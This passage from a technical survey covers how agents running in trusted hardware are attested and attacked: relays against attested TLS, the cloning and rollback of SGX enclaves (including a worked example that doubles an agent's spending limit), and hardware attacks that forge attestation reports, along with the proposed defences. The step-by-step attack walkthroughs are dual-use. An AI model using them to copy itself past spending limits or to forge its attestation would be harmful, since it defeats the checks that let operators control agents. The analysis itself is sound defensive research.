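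That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Once the server's key has leaked, the relay attack lets an impostor's connection look fully attested to the client, so the attestation report adds no protection against the impostor. The attack doesn't let someone who controls only the network defeat a sound TEE that binds its reports to the server's key.

### Tying the report to the server's key share

Gu and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the handshake as it is. Their system, TLSLatch, puts the server's key share in the report instead of its public signing key:

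*b* = Hash("server", group, *g*ʸ)

Here "group" identifies the mathematical group used in the key exchange. A monitoring program inside the protected virtual machine first confirms that *g*ʸ came from a live connection on that machine. The client holds back outgoing data until it has checked the report against the *g*ʸ it received.

Suppose the attacker has the agent's signing key and tries a relay. If the attacker chooses a new *y*, no genuine report covers the resulting share. If the attacker forwards the agent's real share, the report matches, but the attacker doesn't know *y* and can't read the data. Gu and colleagues prove that for a random secret of ℓ bits, an attacker with only the signing key can get the client to send it and recover it with probability at most

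2^(−ℓ) + a negligible term.

This is a written proof that depends on trusting the monitoring program, the guest operating system and the TLS software. It doesn't cover an attacker who steals *y* itself, or one who runs a TEE that the client's policy accepts. All seven values in the ProVerif study failed, but none was the server's key share, so the study doesn't settle whether TLSLatch works. Sardar and colleagues argue that a value can't prevent relays unless it contains a shared secret. TLSLatch uses a public value but relies on trusted software to vouch for where it came from.

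The system added only 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds to small requests, but producing a report for every connection limited the server to about 270–290 requests a second. A batch mode reached 2,894 requests a second, but it lets data through before confirming it. The oldest connection in a batch waited more than four seconds on average for confirmation, which would often be too late for payments.

TLSLatch checks a connection only once. Later requests inherit the first decision, even after the two sides change their encryption keys. A bank that wanted a new check before each payment would have to open a new connection each time, which would take only milliseconds on this hardware.

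### Attestation after the handshake

The other repair waits until the handshake is over. TLS lets both ends derive extra secrets from a finished handshake for use by other protocols, through a function called an exporter. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe how version 0.9.0 of Cocos AI uses it. Applied to the bank and the agent, the procedure would be:

1. The two sides complete an ordinary TLS handshake.
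2. The bank sends a fresh nonce over the encrypted connection.
3. The agent computes *E* = Exporter(label, nonce), where the label is a fixed text, and has the hardware sign a report containing Hash(*pk* followed by *E*).
4. The bank computes *E* at its own end and compares.

A relay involves two connections, one between the bank and the attacker and one between the attacker and the agent. Each has its own secrets and so its own *E*. The agent's report contains the value from the second connection, but the bank expects the value from the first. A stolen signing key doesn't help the attacker, because *E* comes from the key exchange. If the attacker instead forwards all the traffic unchanged, there is only one connection, and the attacker can't read it. All this assumes that the approved program only puts the exporter value of its own connection into a report, and never a value supplied by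 the attacker.

Sardar and colleagues prefer this order for two reasons. First, the client hasn't yet authenticated the server during the handshake, so a report sent then is tied to an unknown party, and they think such a report can reach level 2 at most. Second, the bank needs repeated checks, and steps 2 to 4 can run again before every payment on the same connection. If the two sides need that procedure anyway, a second one inside the handshake only adds complexity.

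There is less evidence that the repair works than that the attack does. In April 2026, Sardar was still working with others to verify solutions. Oina and Miladinovic call the new Cocos AI "formally bound" but report no formal analysis of it, though the company had planned to do one before deploying any new binding.

In the IETF's *SEAT* minutes, Paul Wouters raises a practical objection, asking how to stop an application from using the connection before the attestation result has come back. If the report is part of the handshake, the handshake can fail, but a connection that is already open needs something like TLSLatch's gate to hold the application back. The approach is also hard to scale because each connection needs its own report. Flashbots, which builds systems on TEEs, switched to exporter binding for its security and then concluded in *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and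 Performance* that it was a poor fit for large deployments.

*Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), a draft led by Sheffer, keeps attestation in the handshake. It is meant to work with any attestation technology and to let both sides attest. The draft now uses a different value to link the report to the connection and adds a second procedure after the handshake for repeated checks. Sardar and colleagues reply that the new value still lacks a shared secret, and that if the later procedure stops relays, attestation during the handshake is unnecessary. Sheffer is also a co-author, with Sardar and others, of the rival draft, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*. Sardar is therefore the leading critic of one approach and an author of the other, though anyone can rerun the published ProVerif models.

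### The right machine and the wrong task

Even a correct report on the correct connection may not authorise the payment the bank is asked to make. Suppose the importer's invoice agent and payroll agent share a machine. The bank could receive a sound report, a valid signature and a genuine permission to pay salaries, and accept them together for a supplier's invoice. Okutomi (2026), in *A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity*, uses the term "context diversion" for this combination of valid items from different interactions.

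Okutomi's remedy is for the verifier, here the bank, to make a single decision. The agent signs a proof that uses the exporter to tie its permission to the current connection. The bank accepts the agent only if the connection, permission, service, agent, task and any required attestation result all match the values it expects. It must take those values from its own policy or another trusted source, never from the agent's description of itself. If any check fails, the bank refuses everything.

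This would catch the payroll mix-up but not a fraudulent invoice, which falls within the invoice agent's proper task. Many companies also end the encrypted connection at a gateway in front of their servers, so the server behind it can't compute the exporter value it needs to check the agent's proof. Okutomi leaves such arrangements and the exact message formats to further specifications.

### Where the working group stands

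In October 2026, the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page listed only the use-cases document as adopted. Both protocol proposals had been updated in September but were still individual drafts. The group has therefore agreed on a description of the problem but has not chosen between attestation during the handshake and attestation after it.

Some developers have already acted. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was archived in July 2026, and the older handshake draft was withdrawn the next day. Privasys, another company with an affected product, switched two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake in September. According to Sardar and colleagues, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service were still vulnerable that month.

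## Application surveys: clones and rollbacks behind valid attestation

An attestation report on the right connection shows the bank that the approved invoice software is at the other end, but not that only one copy is running. A second copy on the same server can produce an equally valid report.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly on Intel SGX, a TEE that shields part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. An SGX report contains a hash of the enclave's program and the identity of its developer. An enclave can also *seal* data, or encrypt it for storage on the ordinary disk. The processor derives the sealing key from a secret in the chip and either the hash or the developer's identity, so every enclave running the same program on that machine can get the same key.

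Suppose the invoice agent generates its signing key inside an enclave and seals the key to survive a restart. Anyone who controls the server's operating system can then start a second copy of the program, whose enclave unseals the same key. Both copies have the same hash and public key, so the bank can't distinguish them. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel acknowledges SGX has no mechanism for telling such enclaves apart.

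The agent could avoid this by never saving its key. Each copy would then generate its own, and the bank would see two different keys. But the agent would lose its key at every restart, and somebody would have to register a new one.

### Live copies, copies of saved state, and rollback

A live clone includes the memory of the running program. A non-live clone consists only of the program and whatever it has saved to disk. A rollback may involve just one copy, which the attacker restarts from an old saved state. SGX prevents some of these attacks but not others:

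| Attack | What the attacker does | Does SGX prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Live cloning | Copies a running enclave with its memory | Yes. The processor won't assign one enclave's encrypted memory to another |
| Cloning from saved state, on another machine | Copies the program and its sealed files | Yes. The other chip derives a different sealing key |
| Cloning from saved state, on the same machine | Starts the program again | No |
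| Rollback | Restarts the program with an older sealed file | No |

Rollback works because the processor keeps no record of an enclave's state between runs. An old sealed file is genuine and correctly encrypted, so the enclave cannot detect that a newer one exists. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an enclave that enforces an account balance of 300. The account holder sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, which leaves nothing, then restarts the enclave with the first sealed file. This restores the balance to 300, and the holder sends another 100.

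The usual defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number that hardware can raise but not lower. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter to *n* and seals *n* along with the state. After a restart, it accepts a file only if the sealed number equals the counter, so it rejects older files, which contain lower numbers.

SGX's built-in monotonic counters were never very practical. Matetic and colleagues measured 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment, and the memory behind a counter wore out after about 1.05 million writes. An agent that saved its state every ten seconds would reach that limit in four months. Reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the motherboard battery deleted all the counters. Intel's development kit for Linux doesn't include them, according to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*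 (2021). Briongos and colleagues write that SGX applications in the cloud have no hardware counters.

An attacker can also roll back the program itself. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes reinstalling an outdated version with a known flaw to regain access to the data sealed under that version. The bank can refuse reports from old versions, but the old version can still open its files.

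### The survey of 72 applications

Briongos and colleagues took their applications from two curated lists of SGX papers and projects. They excluded attacks, libraries and frameworks, because an attacker can clone only a concrete enclave. They also excluded projects without proper design documents, which made up 55 of the 148 projects in the categories they considered. For the rest, they studied the published description and checked, among other things, whether the application seals its state. They counted an application as vulnerable only if an attacker could exploit the enclave's state in a meaningful way, so causing a crash was not enough.

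They found 14 of the 72 applications, or about 20%, open to cloning. All 14 fall into three classes:

| Type of application | Number | What cloning achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Databases that keep essential records only in memory | 5 | Users of the "same" database see different data |
| Applications that seal their state to disk | 7 | Copies start from one saved state and then diverge |
| Privacy proxies | 2 | The attacker learns which user made which request |

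In the first class, two employees might share a customer database called Aria. An attacker starts two copies and connects one employee to each. Both employees find the attestation report valid, but neither sees the other's updates. In the last class, PrivaTube forwards several viewers' video requests together so that the video server can't tell who asked for what. An attacker who gives each viewer a separate copy of PrivaTube can match every request to a person.

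Databases did worst, with 9 of 14 vulnerable. Eleven of the vulnerable applications had no protection against either cloning or rollback, though seven of these never seal their state and so can't be rolled back. The other three vulnerable applications were among the 16 surveyed that used monotonic counters. The survey therefore shows that counters don't rule out cloning, but not that they are useless.

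One of those three is BI-SGX, which lets researchers run calculations on private data. Its original version didn't seal an item's index number together with the item, so the host could answer a request for one item with another. Other researchers proposed using a monotonic counter as the index. Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, implemented this fix and then defeated it:

1. They started two copies of the enclave and gave each a different data item. Call the counter's value 40.
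2. They let the first copy raise the counter to 41 and paused it, then let the second copy raise it to 42.
3. They let both copies read the counter. Both got 42.
4. Each copy sealed its own item under number 42, so the host could answer a request for item 42 with either one.

The developers agreed to consider cloning in later releases.

Briongos and colleagues carried out few of the attacks they describe and based most of their ratings on design analysis. More than half of the applications have no complete public code to test. The lists also contain many research prototypes, so the 20% figure measures how often designers overlooked cloning, not how many commercial services are vulnerable.

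### An agent with a spending limit

The class of applications that seal their state is the closest to an AI agent. Suppose the importer allows the invoice agent to spend €10,000 a day, and the agent keeps track of this itself. After each payment it raises a monotonic counter and seals the remaining allowance with the new number. An attacker who controls the server's operating system could then double the limit:

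1. The attacker starts two copies from the morning's saved state, which has €10,000 left and the number 40. Each copy finds that the hardware counter is also at 40 and accepts the state.
2. The attacker gives half of the invoices to each copy.
3. The first copy pays €10,000 and saves an allowance of zero. The second copy still has €10,000 in its memory and pays that too.

With *k* copies and a limit of *L*, the agent can spend *kL*. Its software is exactly what the importer approved, and every report and signature is valid. The attack works only if the copies overlap. Briongos and Soriente explain that a copy that starts after the first has saved its state will load the new state, in this case an allowance of zero.

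A more careful program could raise the counter before each payment and refuse to pay unless the result is exactly one more than the number in its own memory. If two copies both remember 40, the first would get 41 and pay, while the second would get 42 and stop. But a crash after the counter rises and before the agent saves the new number would lock out an honest agent, because its saved state would contain 40 while the hardware counter stood at 41.

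It is simpler for the bank to track the agent's total spending, so that every copy draws on the same allowance. This doesn't help if the agent pays through several banks and no single service records all its spending.

### Confidential virtual machines

The survey covers only SGX, so its 20% figure doesn't apply to TEEs that shield a whole virtual machine.

AMD's SEV-SNP protects a running machine's memory by keeping a table of which machine owns each page and checking every access against it. According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), this defends against a host that remaps pages, injects new ones or rolls memory back, although attackers with physical access can replay old memory in other ways.

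The disk needs separate protection. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) addresses storage rollback in confidential virtual machines. Users can move existing applications into these machines unchanged, but an application written for an ordinary server is unlikely to check whether its disk is up to date.

Cloud companies also move running virtual machines from one server to another, for example to carry out repairs. This is a form of live copying, which SGX rules out, and it is safe only if the original stops. On SEV-SNP, a protected machine called a migration agent enforces the rules for such moves and supplies the necessary secrets. But *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) points out that AMD doesn't specify how a migration agent should behave or how the machine's state should travel securely over the network. Whether one invoice agent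 could become two therefore depends on the migration agent, and the bank would have to know which one the cloud company uses. A snapshot raises the same issue, because somebody might try to resume the saved machine more than once.

Moving an agent to another machine also makes rollback harder to prevent. A hardware counter belongs to one machine, and *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) notes that transferring its state securely is not trivial. An agent that arrives without its counter has nothing to compare its saved counter value with.

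An attacker may not need migration. A host can start the same disk image twice, and both machines will have the same measurement. If the importer's key server releases the agent's signing key to any machine with that measurement, both will receive it. NEC Laboratories Europe raises this problem for services that start enclaves and supply their secrets while the owner is offline. Such a service must limit the number of running copies, because unrestricted copying makes these attacks more effective.

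### Registries and shared counters

The importer could use a trusted registry that allows only one live invoice agent at a time:

1. When an instance starts, it generates a new key pair that it keeps only in memory, and sends the registry an attestation report covering the public key.
2. The registry checks whether another instance holds a current lease. If not, it grants one to the new key for, say, five minutes.
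3. The instance renews the lease while it runs, and the bank accepts signatures only from the key that currently holds it.

A clone started from saved state has a different key and can't get a lease while the original keeps renewing. If the original crashes, its replacement has to wait up to five minutes for the old lease to expire.

The bank must check the instance's key on every message. A page of *case studies* on blockchains that use TEEs describes a flaw in the Secret Network that shows why. Every copy of a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) has its own address there, even if two copies share the same code and machine, but the address wasn't cryptographically tied to users' queries. An attacker could change the address in a query and have a clone answer it with the wrong data. Tying the address to the query would prevent this, but not rollback.

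The registry itself must also be trustworthy and protected against cloning and rollback. ROTE spreads this trust over several machines, each running an enclave that stores counters for the others. When the invoice agent's state changes, its machine raises the agent's counter and sends proof of the change to the group. It saves the new state only after enough machines have confirmed the change. After a restart, it retrieves the latest counter value from the group and rejects any older saved state.

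The group must be large enough to tolerate some failures. Suppose that *f* of its *n* machines are under an attacker's control and up to *u* others may be unreachable at any moment. An update then reaches at least *n* − *u* machines, and a later query gets answers from at least *n* − *u*. These two sets share at least

2(*n* − *u*) − *n* = *n* − 2*u*

machines. At least one machine in the overlap has to be honest, so the overlap must contain at least *f* + 1 machines. This gives Matetic and colleagues' formula for the group size:

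*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1.

To tolerate one compromised machine and one unreachable one, the importer needs four machines.

A ROTE update took only 1 to 2 milliseconds on a fast local network, far less than an SGX counter update. Groups spread over distant sites were much slower. But an attacker can still defeat ROTE by resetting the whole group to its initial state, which is easier if all the machines are in one company's data centre.

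ROTE is also vulnerable during setup. An attacker who clones the enclaves while the group is forming ends up with two groups, each with its own set of counters. ROTE therefore relies on a trusted administrator to set up the group. A later system, NARRATOR, uses a blockchain instead. Each new enclave checks the blockchain for its machine's identifier and does not join if it is already there.

### Detecting a clone through the processor's cache

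Briongos and Soriente's CloneBuster detects clones without an outside party. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data that all programs on the processor share. The cache is divided into sets, each with 16 places on the processor they tested. The enclave fills more than half of the places in certain sets, for example 12 of 16, and keeps rereading its data. If the enclave is alone, the data usually stays in the cache and the reads are fast. A clone tries to fill 12 places in the same sets, but 24 items don't fit into 16 places, so the copies keep pushing out each other's data and both detect slower reads.

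The operating system might try to hide the copies from each other by steering them to different cache sets. Ten bits of a memory address determine the set. The enclave controls six of them and the operating system controls four, so the operating system can choose among 2⁴ = 16 sets, and CloneBuster watches all 16. Running the copies in turn doesn't hide them either, because a copy that resumes will find its data gone from the cache.

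The 2026 paper reports an F1 score of up to 0.99, even with a program that used the cache heavily running alongside. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct (*P*) and the share of clones detected (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The 2023 paper gives a maximum of 0.999. CloneBuster slowed applications by at most 4% and added about 800 lines of code.

A detector with a high score can still raise frequent false alarms. With 12 places filled and the simplest detection rule, CloneBuster wrongly reported a clone in 0.2% of checks on an otherwise idle machine and in 2% when computer-vision software kept the processor busy. If the invoice agent made one check before each of 200 daily payments, it would raise a false alarm every two or three days on the idle machine and about four times a day on the busy one. Another program can also trigger alarms deliberately by filling the same part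 of the cache. Briongos and Soriente treat this as a denial-of-service attack and leave it out of scope.

CloneBuster assumes that an attacker controls the operating system but that the cloud company is honest about its processors. It doesn't yet handle an operating system that slows down the thread CloneBuster uses as a clock, though the researchers think this is fixable. It also can't detect rollback, so an application still needs a monotonic counter.

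CloneBuster can permit a fixed number of copies, *N*, if each fills fewer places. Each copy must fill *m* places, where 16/(*N* + 1) < *m* ≤ 16/*N*. If two copies are permitted, each can fill six places, because two copies need 12 and a third would bring the total to 18. Since every copy must fill at least one place, the method can't permit more than 16 copies, which is too few for the importer's twenty month-end agents if they all run on one machine.

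### Renewal that uses up the old token

A server can also detect clones from the outside, without knowing anything about the agent's hardware, if each renewal token works only once:

1. The agent presents its current token, *T*₁, and signs a fresh challenge.
2. The server checks that *T*₁ is the latest token it issued to this agent, marks it as spent and sends back *T*₂.
3. If anyone presents *T*₁ again, the server raises an alarm and stops renewing the agent's credential.

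OAuth has a similar method called refresh-token rotation. Each time a client uses a refresh token to get a new access token, it also receives a new refresh token and can't use the old one again. If the server receives the old refresh token a second time, two parties probably hold it.

Ganesan adapts the signature counter from WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, for agents. If the counter fails to rise, the service revokes the agent's credential.

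Suppose the invoice agent renews its credential every five minutes and an attacker clones the agent at 12:00. Both copies hold *T*₁. The clone renews at 12:01 and receives *T*₂. The original tries to renew at 12:03 with *T*₁, which the server has already marked as spent, and this triggers the alarm. If both copies renew at least once in every interval Δ, both will present *T*₁, and so trigger the alarm, within Δ of the copying.

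The clone may keep working after the alarm, because the alarm doesn't reach services that check access tokens locally. If an access token lasts for time *A*, the clone can act for up to Δ + *A* after the copying, or ten minutes if both are five minutes. It could avoid the alarm by never renewing, but then it could act only until the copied access token expires. A heartbeat, by contrast, limits how long a thief can act after a shutdown but doesn't reveal the theft.

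The same rule detects some rollbacks. An agent restarted from a state saved that morning presents the morning's token, which the server has already recorded as used.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) applies this idea to every step an agent takes. The agent is a small neural network whose state is recorded on a test version of the Solana blockchain. Each step must refer to the latest recorded state and replaces it with a new one. In one test, Suzuki submitted two steps that referred to the same state. The blockchain accepted the first and rejected the second, so a clone can't create a second history for the agent. But anyone who steals the agent's private key has full authority over the agent, and the design has no way to recover from the theft.

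### False alarms and silent clones

When a spent token is presented, the server can detect that two parties have used it but can't identify the original. In the example, the clone renewed first and the real agent triggered the alarm. Requesting a new attestation report may not help, because two copies on one SGX machine produce the same measurement. The server has to cut off both, and somebody at the importer must stop every copy and enrol a new agent. An attacker who clones the agent once can therefore disable it, even if the clone never makes a payment.

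If the attacker stops the original first, there is no alarm, because the clone presents *T*₁, receives *T*₂ and continues as the only user of the chain. To the server, the clone looks the same as an agent that has restarted or moved to another machine. The harm depends on where the clone runs. A clone on the same SGX machine with the latest saved state is equivalent to a restart, and its spending limit still holds. If the agent's key was in ordinary software, the clone may be running on the attacker's computer with the limit removed.

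A thief who keeps access to the original can also avoid detection by letting it renew on time, then copying each new access token and the software key needed to use it. The thief never contacts the renewal server, so no renewal token gets used twice.

Network failures cause the opposite problem, false alarms. If the server receives *T*₁, marks it as spent and sends *T*₂, but the reply gets lost, the agent will present *T*₁ again, just as a clone would. If the network loses one reply in a thousand, an agent that renews every five minutes will cause a false alarm about twice a week, and one that renews every ten seconds will cause nearly nine a day.

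To allow retries, the agent can choose a random number for each renewal, save it before sending the request, and repeat it if it has to try again. The server then resends *T*₂ only to a request with the same number. A clone would choose a different number and set off the alarm, unless the attacker copied the agent while it was waiting for a reply. Without this number, the server could allow retries by accepting *T*₁ until somebody has used *T*₂ and sending the same *T*₂ each time, but clones could then survive indefinitely by taking turns. The original would present *T*₁ and get *T*₂, then the clone would do the same. They could repeat this with *T*₂ and *T*₃ without setting off the alarm.

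Many duplicates are legitimate. The importer may run a spare agent in case the main one fails, restore an agent from a backup after a disk fault, or start twenty copies at the end of the month. If all twenty shared one chain of tokens, the second to renew would trigger the alarm. Each instance therefore needs its own chain under the common agent identifier.

But then an attacker's copy can also request a new chain, and its request will look like one from a legitimate new instance, with a valid attestation report. The server can cap the number of chains, but a fixed cap of twenty leaves room for nineteen clones during the rest of the month, when only one agent runs. The importer would have to raise the cap just before starting the extra copies and lower it when they finish, or have a person approve each new chain.

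## Laboratory attacks: extracted keys and forged attestation

Cloning an agent on SGX requires no flaw in the processor, because Intel didn't design its hardware to tell copies apart. Since September 2025, researchers have also broken the hardware, reading protected memory, copying attestation keys and obtaining valid reports for software that a machine wasn't running. A bank that accepts such a report may mistake an ordinary program on somebody's laptop for a sealed invoice agent.

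Some of these attacks require physical access to the server's memory, but others require only control of the host's software, which a TEE is supposed to withstand.

### Attacks that need physical access

A TEE encrypts its data before sending it from the processor to the memory modules. In four recent attacks, researchers put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the two. They also controlled the host's operating system, as a server's owner would.

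In WireTap and TEE.fail, the interposer only listens. Current server TEEs use repeatable encryption, in which the ciphertext *c* depends only on the key *k*, the memory address *a* and the data *m*:

*c* = Enc(*k*, *a*, *m*)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. An eavesdropper can't decrypt it but can recognise it, and can gradually build a dictionary of ciphertexts with known contents. This is dangerous during signing because the private key determines which values the program looks up in a table. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) recovered an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation. The older SGX on consumer processors varied the encryption with every write, which prevents this. Chip makers dropped that protection from server processors to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1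 terabyte.

WireTap came first, in September 2025, and broke SGX on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the equipment cost as under $1,000 and the time as under 45 minutes. TEE.fail followed four weeks later. It cost about the same, took about 15 minutes and worked on newer DDR5 memory, so it could also attack Intel TDX. The machine it attacked was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust rating.

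Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a machine's other attestation keys, for both SGX and TDX. With it, they could sign a report about any software, on any computer. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's check at the highest level. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. An attacker could therefore falsify both parts of a combined report on an agent and its model.

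On AMD's SEV-SNP, the same team copied signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine but did not take AMD's attestation key. That could be just as bad for the importer, because if the invoice agent signs payments inside such a machine, an attacker may be able to copy the agent's own key and would not need to forge a report. The key leaves traces in the memory traffic even if the agent's program has no function for releasing it.

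Battering RAM, also from 2025, interferes with memory instead of observing its traffic. Its interposer makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach protected contents through the wrong address. KU Leuven, where much of this work was done, puts the cost at under 50 euros. On Intel processors, the attack reads and writes an enclave's data. On AMD processors, it can plant a backdoor in a virtual machine and compromise attestation, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack works only with DDR4 memory, because DDR5's redesigned commands prevent the interposer from redirecting addresses this way.

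*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to interfere with DDR5. The parts for its interposer cost $159, not counting labour or the server, and the device takes minutes to install. After that, the attacker works entirely through software. The attack exploits a missing guarantee called freshness. The processor can confirm that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is current. When the interposer discards a write, the processor later reads the old value, which decrypts without an error. This resembles the rollback of an agent's saved file, except that it happens inside a running machine.

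On Intel TDX, the team used discarded writes to make trusted firmware accept a false record of which memory belongs to which virtual machine, and demonstrated two consequences.

First, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in plain text. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so ten independent attempts would have a 99.9% chance of at least one success. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation status did not change.

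Second, they started a virtual machine running software they chose and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. The genuine chip signed the report, so the team never had to extract a key. Intel's optional stronger integrity mode prevents the debug attack but not this forgery. Enforcing a high memory speed would not help either, because DDRop runs at full speed. According to SecurityWeek, this was one of the defences the WireTap researchers suggested. The team also interfered with protected machines on AMD, but forged reports only on TDX.

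### Attacks through the host's software

An intruder who takes over a cloud company's management software could carry out the next attacks remotely. All of them affect AMD's SEV-SNP.

On AMD processors, a security co-processor sets up SEV-SNP's table of page owners, measures new virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. It relies on the chip's internal network to deliver its memory writes to the right place. Researchers at ETH Zurich have repeatedly found ways for the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, to misroute this traffic.

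One of these attacks, Fabricked, became public in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and could forge attestation reports. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes an attack that made the co-processor write attacker-chosen values into the chip's control settings. The co-processor was a confused deputy, like an agent that follows signing instructions in untrusted text. The attack forged attestation and enabled debug mode on two processor generations, taking 1 to 25 milliseconds and succeeding every time.

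In *Mior* (2026), the team redirected the co-processor's start-up writes to a device they controlled. The co-processor's checks passed, but part of the ownership table in main memory remained uninitialised, so the hypervisor could rewrite its protections. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the device was a graphics card, and the team read and wrote a victim's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software.

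Mior also requires control of the server's BIOS (its start-up firmware). The team tested it on one processor with a BIOS they had modified, which is a fair test because AMD's security model for SEV-SNP treats the BIOS as untrusted.

*SKYFALL* describes a different cause, which is that the processor leaves some of a virtual machine's data in its cache, where privileged software can recover it. The researchers obtained the contents of a machine's registers and a disk-encryption key, but the attack doesn't forge attestation reports. To catch the key, they modified the victim's operating system to pause at the right moment, though they think an attacker could step through an unmodified one.

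A fifth attack works remotely and does lasting damage. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret seed behind the attestation key on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. An AMD chip normally gets a new attestation key with each firmware update, but it derives those keys from the seed, so anyone who has the seed should be able to compute the later keys too.

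| Attack | Product | Access | Equipment cost | Secrets read? | Attestation key taken? | Reports forged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical and host software | Under $1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical and host software | About $50 | Yes | Possible on SGX, according to Intel | Attestation compromised on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical and host software | Under $1,000 | Yes | Intel only | Intel only |
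| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical and host software | $159 in parts | Yes, on TDX | No | Yes, on TDX |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| BREAKFAST | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software and BIOS | A device such as a graphics card | Yes | No | Yes |
| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | None | Yes | No | No |
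| Milan seed extraction | AMD EPYC Milan | Host software | None | The seed | Yes, through the seed | Possible with the seed |

None of the four interposer attacks extracts keys from a separate TPM chip or HSM, because a key stored there never enters main memory. A bank worried about physical attacks therefore can't rely on Ganesan's scale, which ranks a TEE above such a chip.

### What the makers will fix

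Chip makers have generally patched the software attacks but declined to patch the physical ones. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to resist attackers with an interposer and that it would not list the attacks as vulnerabilities. It recommends the stronger integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. A month later, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) added the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors but left the policy unchanged. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption in existing chips.

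AMD likewise announced no fix for attacks such as Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

The makers published these limits before the attacks, so they broke no promise. But some customers use TEEs because they don't trust whoever has the machine. The Ritual employee's post describes blockchain networks that let anyone join from any location with a valid report. After WireTap and TEE.fail, every network that published a response either already had further admission checks or added them.

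For Mior and Skyfall, AMD lists firmware and processor updates dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attacks made the news. It planned to send server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, with fixes for embedded chips later. Customers must get these updates from their server manufacturers, so some servers will remain vulnerable for longer. AMD also assigned two vulnerability numbers to the flaws behind BREAKFAST.

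A bank can encourage patching by refusing reports from old firmware, though this shuts out any honest company that hasn't installed its updates. The policy doesn't stop a TEE.fail attacker, whose machine is fully updated, or someone who can compute the keys for new firmware from a stolen Milan seed.

### Enrolling a false agent

Suppose an attacker buys a used server, extracts its attestation key and switches it off. An issuer gives credentials to any agent that runs approved invoice software in a genuine TEE. The attacker can now enrol from a laptop:

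1. The attacker generates an ordinary key pair in software, and the issuer sends a nonce.
2. The attacker writes a report with the approved measurement, a current firmware version and the hash of the new public key and the nonce, and signs it with the stolen attestation key.
3. The issuer follows the certificates up to the chip maker's root, finds the right hash and issues a credential.

The agent's key is in a text file, and any program may be using it. The attacker can repeat the process for a thousand agents at almost no extra cost. At the prices in Drake's email draft, a thousand USB tokens would cost $20,000.

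The attacker may also obtain other people's secrets, because some systems release a signing key or password to any machine with the right measurement. WireTap demonstrated this on a test version of the Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep data confidential. Joining with a forged report gave the attacker the secret seed that the network's members share.

Besides checking the report, an issuer can make it harder to pose as the importer's own agent by tying the importer's identifier to a particular chip or by asking the importer to approve each new key. With either safeguard, the issuer will reject a report signed with a key from somebody else's server.

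Frequent renewal does nothing against a forger who has been admitted. If the bank demands a new report every ten seconds, the forger must sign 8,640 reports a day, which a laptop can do in well under a minute. Each signature covers the bank's latest nonce, so it is fresh. Tying the report to the connection, a defence against relays, doesn't help either, because the forger puts their own end of the connection in the report.

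DDRop and Mior give the attacker less freedom. The false measurement is inside one compromised server, which has to keep running because its chip signs the reports. But the chip will repeat the false measurement whenever the bank asks for a report.

If the attacker enrols at time *t*(enrolled) and the chip maker revokes the stolen key at *t*(revoked), the exposure window is at most

*W* = *t*(revoked) − *t*(enrolled) + *D* + *A*,

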